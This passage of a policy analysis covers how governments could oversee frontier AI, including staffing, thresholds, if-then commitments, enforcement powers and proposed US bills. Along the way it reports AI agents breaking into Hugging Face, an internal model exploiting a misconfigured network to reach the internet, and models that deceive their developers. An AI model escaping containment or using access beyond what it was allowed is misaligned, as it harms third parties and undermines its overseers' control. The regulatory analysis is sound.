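All of these bodies compete for the same few people. Job advertisements for the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call for the 40 posts in 2027, is open only to EU citizens with a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Many European specialists have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris, and may not want to live in Brussels.

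Recruitment is also slow. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that applicants had taken other jobs while waiting. The Office had still not filled the post of lead scientific adviser about nine months after applications closed. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a commentary on that post by the think tank CFG, calls talent the "number one bottleneck".

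AISI shows that a government body can recruit more successfully than the AI Office has. It pays more than ordinary civil service posts do, hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and has unusual freedom from bureaucracy. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. It is hard to know how much pay contributed, because AISI differs from the AI Office in many other ways. Some researchers may also prefer studying models to enforcing a law.

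Governments could afford to pay specialists more, even if they could not match the companies' best offers. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times CAISI's budget, but much less than a developer spends on one frontier model. It may be harder to justify the salaries within government, where colleagues and politicians would ask why a model tester earns several times as much as a senior official.

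Faster hiring looks like the best value, since it costs almost nothing and stops agencies from losing people who already want the job. The EU's latest call will not help much. Applicants had to express interest by 8 September 2026, but the Commission may fill the posts at any time in 2027, or postpone or cancel them, depending on the budget. Contracts last one year at first, with extensions up to six. An engineer with a secure job and valuable shares would take quite a risk by moving. Agencies cannot skip security checks on people who will handle unreleased models, but they could start the checks earlier or let new staff begin with work that involves no secrets.

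Secondments, in which another employer lends staff for a limited time, could bring in people who would never become civil servants. They would work well for academics, nonprofit researchers and testers from allied governments. Borrowing staff from frontier developers is much riskier, because they would see rivals' secrets and then return to their employers. They could still teach government staff how training runs work, if they took no part in decisions about particular models.

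Winter and Bullock's proposal for a reserve corps of private-sector experts would give a government more experts to call on in an emergency. The EU's panel already resembles a small corps, since its members have other jobs, have signed confidentiality declarations and work on particular tasks when the Office needs them. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants. But the panel's special meeting took place 80 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The panel was not designed for emergencies, and a corps meant for them would need contracts, security clearances and regular exercises in advance. In a crisis, many of its best members might also be busy at the company where the crisis began. A corps could supplement a permanent team that knows the models, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

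### Political control and industry influence

CAISSI's problems include leadership turnover as well as pay. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Their move would be a serious loss for such a small body, even if all three kept working on AI.

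The centre also suddenly stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Publication lets other researchers find mistakes and makes it harder to change a conclusion quietly. The US road safety agency, for example, publishes the data from its crash tests.

The centre's name has changed along with its position. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then gave it its present name in autumn 2026. These changes show how easily an administration can redefine a body without its own statute, though they reveal little about the quality of its tests. Experts considering a job there may wonder what it will be doing in two years.

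The Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that President Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI" (superintelligence, the president's preferred term for AI). It did not say who sees the centre's findings first or whether anyone can change them.

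There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also make intervention more likely. In the earlier worked example, the politically constrained authority had a 30 per cent chance of reaching a decision. If access to the president doubled that to 60 per cent, the authority would do better overall unless the reliability of its judgement fell by more than half, from 90 per cent to below 45. But political pressure would probably distort its judgement most in the most important cases.

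Industry can influence a testing body without going through politicians. Companies give AISI and CAISI access voluntarily, so a company that receives a harsh report might refuse to let them test its next model. Staff who came from a developer, or who hope to join one, may judge it leniently. Barring staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave would reduce that temptation, but it would also make government jobs less attractive to people who are already hard to hire. OpenAI wants more money and support for the American centre. It may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a familiar one to a stricter regulator.

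A legal right of access would stop a developer from punishing testers for a critical report, but a president could still dismiss the testing body's director. A fixed term for the director would help protect testers from politicians, as would a duty to send the same findings to Congress and the White House at the same time. Congress could provide both in a short law that placed almost no burden on developers.

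The AI Office has a firmer legal position, though the Commission is a political body too. The Commission chooses the panel's members, appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation and controls the Office's budget. It also wants European AI companies to succeed. In October it faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An authority in that position could let a case drop without being told to, by assigning too few people to it.

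## Deciding when to act: thresholds and triggers

Even with good tests and advisers, an authority has to decide how much evidence is enough to act. It can decide when a case comes up, or it can set a trigger in advance, which is a condition that creates a duty, starts a review or grants a power to intervene. Most triggers contain a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, and whoever sets it is guessing that it will still be useful in a few years.

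### Automatic triggers, reviews and open judgement

An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as a model or company meets a set condition. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ calculations has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and no official has to decide anything first. A review trigger only requires someone to review the case. When the EU's scientific panel sends an alert, the AI Office has to consider it but may close it. Under open judgement, officials decide when to act without a set condition. California's Attorney General, for example, decided for himself that the Hugging Face break-in justified a subpoena.

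This comparison of the three approaches extends the earlier worked example to 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Losses are unchanged at 100 for a dangerous model left alone, 28 for one the authority stops and 8 for a safe one it stops by mistake. A test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 safe ones. An automatic trigger stops all 27. In a review, experts examine the 27 before any are stopped, confirm 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and dismiss five in six of the safe ones. Under open judgement, the authority performs as in the original example, stopping seven in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones.

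| Approach | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Automatic trigger | 9 | 1 | 18 | 496 |
| Review, no harm while waiting | 8.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 441 |
| Review, waiting adds 10 to the harm from each model stopped | 8.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 522 |
| Temporary stop during the review | 8.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 468 |
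| Open judgement | 7 | 3 | 9 | 568 |

The review does best if nothing goes wrong while the experts deliberate. If the delay adds more than about 7 units of harm for each dangerous model they stop, the automatic trigger does better. Holding back flagged models during the review avoids much of this problem. The table assumes a loss of 1 unit for each model held back, and even with 27 such losses, the authority does better than with an automatic trigger.

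False alarms matter more when danger is rare. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the automatic trigger loses 194, almost twice as much as doing nothing, while a prompt review loses 68. So an automatic stop suits a rare danger only if the test is very precise. A less precise test is acceptable for an automatic duty to file a report, because a false alarm then wastes only some paperwork.

The table omits one advantage of open judgement, which is that it can catch a danger nobody thought to list. California's reporting thresholds did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so an official had to use discretion to pursue it. But open judgement doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, and an official who would rather avoid a fight with a large company can always wait for more evidence. A trigger requires the official to decide whether to act.

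### What a threshold can measure

| Threshold | Example | When an authority can check it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁶ calculations in SB 53 | Before training | Developers get the same abilities from less computing |
| Training cost | $100 million in SB 1047 | Before training | Chips get cheaper and methods improve |
| Company size | $500 million in yearly revenue in SB 53 | Once a year, from the accounts | Inflation, and small companies building powerful models |
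| Capability | Helping a novice make a biological weapon | After testing | Tests become too easy, and other tools change what counts as extra help |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | After the harm, or by forecasting it | Inflation, and new kinds of harm outside the definition |

Computing power is popular as a threshold because an authority can check it early and almost without argument. Its weakness is that a given result takes less computing power as efficiency improves. Patel and Han measured an improvement by a factor of about 44 between 2019 and 2025, an average of nearly a factor of two each year. If that pace continued and held for frontier models, a result that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need 10²⁵ in less than four years.

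Revenue tests exempt start-ups, but a company can build a dangerous model before it earns anything. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no product. The framework also accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

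A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to define the capability. A proposal to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, shows how hard this can be. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the pause would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Companies already do both to some extent, so a pause that covered them would stop a lot of ordinary work, but it might never apply if it excluded them.

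Harm thresholds look the most concrete. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, US bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage. The EU's longer list may still have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that "serious harm to property" in the AI Act seems to mean harm to physical objects. On that reading, the Act's basic definition of a serious incident would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, though the Commission has tried to work around this in guidelines.

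The same kind of numerical threshold can also limit a company's responsibility. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill.

### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

Winter and Bullock cite the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of one that aged badly. The bill actually required both that training use more than 10²⁶ calculations and that this computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

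DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the base model behind its reasoning model R1, took about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.6 million, about one-eighteenth of the threshold. This is not the full cost of developing the model, but it is a fair guide to what would have counted under the bill, which covered only the computing used for training.

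V3 would not have met the other condition either. A common rule of thumb is that, for each piece of text, training takes six calculations per active parameter (a weight the model uses at each step). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a thirtieth of the Californian computing threshold and a third of the EU's, so neither would have covered V3 automatically.

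Still, "obsolete" is a little strong. The leading American developers were spending far more than DeepSeek, and a high threshold would still have covered the newest and most capable models. Whether it matters that the threshold misses cheaper models depends on the danger. A government that wants early warning of new abilities can concentrate on the most expensive models. But if it is worried about a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, the fifth model to acquire that ability is as dangerous as the first, and may be more dangerous if anyone can download it.

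### Definitions that an agency can change

Winter and Bullock want legislatures to leave the definition of a frontier model to an agency, which can revise it without a new law. Earlier versions of SB 1047 came closer to this, and Winter and Bullock think lawmakers added the $100 million cost threshold to reassure start-ups. The final bill still let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold could change only with inflation, and a model had to meet both to be covered. The agency could therefore have lowered the computing threshold and still missed a model as cheap as DeepSeek's.

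The EU has a more useful arrangement. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations when better algorithms or chips make it outdated. It does this through a delegated act, a measure it writes under a power the legislature has given it. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. By comparison, the AI Act itself took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

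The Commission can also designate a single model as having systemic risk without changing the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. This is the part of the Act best suited to a model like DeepSeek's, which reached a high level of capability with little computing power.

California chose something in between for SB 53. A state department will review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

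The objection to letting agencies adjust thresholds is that it is less democratic. Winter and Bullock agree that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and that in the United States it can be unconstitutional to give them unsupervised control over questions of great importance. They propose delegating narrow powers and keeping the agency answerable to Congress and the White House. Companies that fail to weaken a law in public may also find it easier to persuade an agency to raise a threshold. The European model deals with this reasonably well, because elected politicians can block a change but don't have to find time to pass one.

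### If-then commitments and promises to pause

Another way to handle uncertainty is to make a rule depend on what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must delay release, or even development, until certain protections are in place. One of Karnofsky's examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that customers had no easy way of getting that help. People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away does not expect to need the protections soon.

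Companies had already begun to make such promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments that included not developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a company might check one of those thresholds. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the company measures how much more often the first group succeeds.

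The "if" in an if-then commitment is only as reliable as these tests, as Open Philanthropy warned when it invited proposals for better ones, and the results can come late, as they did in METR's review of Anthropic's July models. One remedy is for a company to apply the protections when it can't rule the capability out. Anthropic did this in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, adding stronger filters and security without having established that the model needed them. This is decent evidence that a company will keep an if-then commitment when the required protections are not too burdensome.

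Promises to pause have held up less well. Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but the company dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic would consider a delay mainly if it led the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

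Anthropic's argument has some merit, because in Li Gan's model of a race, most of the benefit disappears when only one company slows down. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. A government can learn very little about what a company will do at a critical point from a commitment that gives way as soon as competition makes it hard to keep. This also suggests that someone other than the company should make the rule. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying that the world might benefit from a slowdown if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

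Companies sometimes pause training after an incident. Lorica describes how, in September, an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to gain limited internet access, and the company paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. A threshold set in advance seems to have played little part in the pause, and OpenAI itself decided how long it should last.

### The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

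On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could prevent the release or use of a model only when it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers might pay, would report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

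The Department could not then stop the model on its own authority. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators.

The numbers in the draft resemble those in California's SB 53, which determine which risks a company has to write about. The draft would instead use them to set the minimum danger that allows the government to step in. A number that is sensible for deciding what a company must write about may be far too high for deciding when the government can act.

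The word "imminent" may be the bigger obstacle. Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker might need a year to gather materials and learn the techniques, so no attack is imminent on the day of release, even though that is the last day on which blocking the release would work. The reported wording also leaves unclear how likely the harm has to be. A judge could easily find a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths too remote, although it is worse on average than 60 certain deaths.

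Critics focused on how hard the power would be to use. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, noted that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin also thinks the bill could make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Bullock objected that evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could correct a mistake.

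The draft only partly matches the framework Anthropic published in June, though Anthropic's spokesperson defended it as a set of "sensible policies" that represent that framework. The framework does list court enforcement and narrow discretion among the ways to prevent abuse, but it would also let an agency seek remedies when an assessment finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" or when a company has skipped a required evaluation. The draft allows action only when harm is imminent, whereas under the framework, imminence is a reason for faster action, including temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them.

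The better defence is that governments can misuse such a power. Hashim, though very critical of the bill, describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A judge is a sensible safeguard against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but that risk does little to justify the high bar or the ban on updating standards. A temporary stop followed by quick judicial review would protect companies nearly as well, and in the worked example it was among the better approaches when waiting is dangerous.

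The draft also fits poorly with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for, which is binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA makes manufacturers show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Under the draft, the government would instead have to show that a model is dangerous. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The official also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

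### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

A month later, on 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a trigger that companies could check before a model was finished. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

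Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, which means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

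A fairly small change in the score separates a 2022 chatbot from a model that can do original mathematics, and nobody knew beforehand at what score that ability would appear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, made this point when OpenAI published its figures. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit, since the next dangerous ability might appear at 0.70 or at 0.74.

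*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises two principles that Altman and Brockman set out. Limits on how capable AI may be relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable themselves, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is therefore an if-then commitment whose condition and required response are still unspecified. If companies are free to withdraw, it has the same weakness as the earlier promises to pause.

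Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the disclosure and offering to work on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward good outputs. A cap on loss would encourage companies to stop pretraining just short of the limit and focus on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

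A company could also game the measure, since each developer now tests its models on its own private code. A cap would penalise low loss, so a company would have a reason to choose unusually difficult text, on which every model does worse. The authority could prevent this by keeping its own secret collection of text for the tests. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's two essays, includes independent evaluators working inside the companies.

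These objections are much stronger against a cap than against a trigger for review. If a fall in loss only brought in the testers, a badly chosen threshold would waste a few weeks of their time. An authority could therefore use several triggers and start a review when any one of them was met, so a company could not avoid review by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Besides loss and capability scores, the authority could use the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. A binding limit on growth, which the SAFE AI Act would allow the government to impose, needs a more reliable measure than any of these, because a mistake would stop a company's work or let a dangerous model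 through.

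## What an authority can order

A trigger determines when officials must review a case. What they can then do about a dangerous model depends on which orders the law allows and whether any order can still make a difference.

### Eight powers, from mildest to strongest

| Power | When it works | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | At any time, even before training starts | The company never looked into the danger, or gives misleading answers |
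| Test a model | Once post-training has produced a working model | Testers have too little time, skill or computing power |
| Order a correction | Between a bad test and wide use, or after an incident | Nobody knows a reliable repair, or nobody checks it |
| Delay or restrict release | Just before release | A thief already has the weights, or the danger arises inside the company |
| Recall a model | After release, while the company still runs every copy | Other people hold copies |
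| Limit internal use | Before staff and AI agents start relying on the model | Officials do not know that the model exists |
| Cap capability growth | Before a large training run or a big expansion of automated research | No measure is reliable enough, or rivals are out of reach |
| Halt training | Before or during a run | The dangerous model already exists, or the work moves elsewhere |

The ranking is rough, since a two-week halt to training may cost a company less than a permanent ban on selling a finished model. Halting training is the harshest step in the table, even though training comes first, when officials have the least evidence. An authority that wants to act early, with little evidence, will usually do better to demand the company's plans and make the training run conditional on better security.

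Oversight schemes are often vague about orders to correct a problem. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) identifies this gap in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. The draft would have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but a developer that did both might not have had to fix what the auditor found. A useful order would name the defect, set a deadline and require testers to check the repair. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an authority could have ordered OpenAI to seal its test environment and then tried to break out of it. A model that deceives its developer is harder to correct because nobody has a dependable way to repair it, and the only sensible correction may be to stop using it.

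A law can require a company to get approval before it releases a model, or it can let the release go ahead unless the government blocks it in time. A slow or understaffed office holds up harmless models under the first system and lets dangerous ones through under the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Officials can also restrict a release without stopping it, for instance by allowing vetted security researchers to use the model while the company keeps the weights private.

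An authority can also set graded limits on a company's internal use of its models. It might cap how many agents the company runs at once, deny them access to the systems that train new models, or require a person to approve their changes to important code. A total ban would usually defeat its own purpose, because the company's safety staff must use a model to study it.

A halt to training does limited lasting damage because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume the run where it stopped. If 100,000 chips sat idle and each would have rented for $2 an hour, a 30-day halt would waste about $144 million, or less if the company found other work for them. The lost time matters more than the money to a company in a race. A halt is difficult to enforce because reinforcement learning consists largely of having a model attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary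 use from outside the data centre. Inspectors would need the company's records of what its chips were doing, and a national order would still apply only within that country's borders.

### Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act

The EU already has a graduated set of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, mostly through its AI Office, has been able to enforce three articles of the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models:

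- **Article 91, documents:** The Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers have to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they comply. It must give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
- **Article 92, evaluations:** The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents leave compliance in doubt, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It has to consult the AI Board first. It can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
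- **Article 93, measures:** The Commission can require a developer to meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it orders a developer to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

At each stage, the Office may begin with a "structured dialogue". If a developer offers in the last of these dialogues to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Such a settlement is much quicker than a legal fight over a recall, but if the developer understands the model better than the Office does, the Office may accept an offer that requires little of the developer.

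The same maximum fine applies whether a company withholds a document or ignores a recall. A company that expects a recall therefore risks little more in fines by refusing access to the evidence that would justify one.

So far the Commission has taken only mild steps. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about models that had breached containment. A misleading answer could bring a fine if those were formal demands under Article 91, but not if the exchange was informal. As of early December, the Commission appears to have issued no order under Article 93. Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, and a first case built on good evidence would be worth some delay.

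The Act's narrow scope limits the Commission more than the Office's caution does. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission cannot halt a training run. It also has little power over a model that a company uses only inside its Californian offices. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack European computers. The Commission's leverage comes from American developers wanting European customers, so it has some influence over models nearing release and very little over earlier stages.

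### The three American bills

Congress has considered giving a US regulator stronger powers, mostly in the second half of 2026. Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the draft became a bill in only seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

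Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The day before, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each of the bills they discuss would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. The last provision is new. The July version of FRONTIER would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the think tank Foundation for American Innovation explained at the time.

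| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department; the July text creates an Under Secretary for AI Security | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with new powers for its testing centre |
| Tester | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
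| Standard for blocking a model | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Internal use | The July text makes developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal as well as external deployment |
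| Start date | In the July text, 180 days for the main regulations and a year for safety frameworks and audits | None given by Hashim and colleagues | Emergency halting orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is better than a test of imminence because it gives weight to a small chance of a huge disaster. But it also allows a very dangerous model if the expected benefits are large enough. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and a developer that could credibly promise medical advances saving 5,000 lives would have a good argument for going ahead. Verifiers would be comparing two highly uncertain numbers, and the developer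 would have better data on both.

The July text would require such an assessment only of the largest developers, those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion would need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. A laboratory that had spent $9 billion would therefore be audited for compliance with its own framework, but no verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough.

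The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but not lower them. Allowing only increases makes sense for keeping up with inflation and keeping small companies out, but much less sense for computing power, because efficiency improves so quickly. Faced with a model like DeepSeek's, the regulator could not lower the computing threshold to cover it.

Other parts of the July text are well designed. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is killed or injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not. A verification organisation can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the company then failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason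 to report problems, whereas Bullock thinks the Illinois law would reward lenient auditors. The July text also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a correction becomes mandatory, which partly closes the gap in the June draft.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three, but its July version contained one of the strongest powers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. A bill can thus impose light everyday duties while allowing severe action in an emergency, which is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. Hashim had earlier judged FRONTIER considerably stronger than Anthropic's draft bill.

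In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The main difference between MONITOR and SAFE is that MONITOR gives testing to private verifiers, while SAFE gives it to government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a network of private assessors would have to start from nothing, and that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. That seems right for now. If dozens of companies built frontier models, private verifiers would look more attractive because they could grow faster than a government office.

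SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of development. The testing centre could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to check than one on capabilities, because officials can count chips and agents more reliably than they can measure a model's ability. However, a company that found a more efficient method could still speed up without exceeding the limit.

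The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability works even when officials miss a danger or prefer not to act, because victims can sue. It does little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or kill the people entitled to compensation.

All three proposals, like Grassley's whistleblower bill, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities.

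### The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait

If Congress passed SAFE on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would begin 18 months later, in September 2028. In Li Gan's scenario, the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed. If that period began the day the president signed the bill, it would end the day the evaluators got their legal powers. The scenario may well be too fast, but the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 took only nine months.

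The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders during the wait. In a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This authority would suit a case like the July break-in, in which agents were attacking another company's computers, if officials learned of it in time. It is less suited to a model that gradually takes over a company's research, because the danger may never look immediate. The bill would delay the powers that fit that case, which are testing before internal use, limits on growth and required human oversight.

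Under the delay, officials could also stop a model well before they had the right to examine one. Until then, they would have to rely on voluntary testing, whistleblowers, state reporting laws and the news. They would miss many dangers and probably raise more false alarms, since they could not check worrying reports themselves. In the worked example, enough missed dangers and false alarms made the option worse than doing nothing.

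Officials need time to draft safety standards, publish them for comment and answer objections, and companies need time to prepare. The testing centre would also have to grow a great deal before it could place staff in every major developer. But most of this concerns the standards. A right to enter a company, read its records and test its models needs no technical standard, and a small team could begin within weeks. FRONTIER's July text allowed 180 days for its main regulations. The White House has moved faster, asking developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, though no law backs the request.

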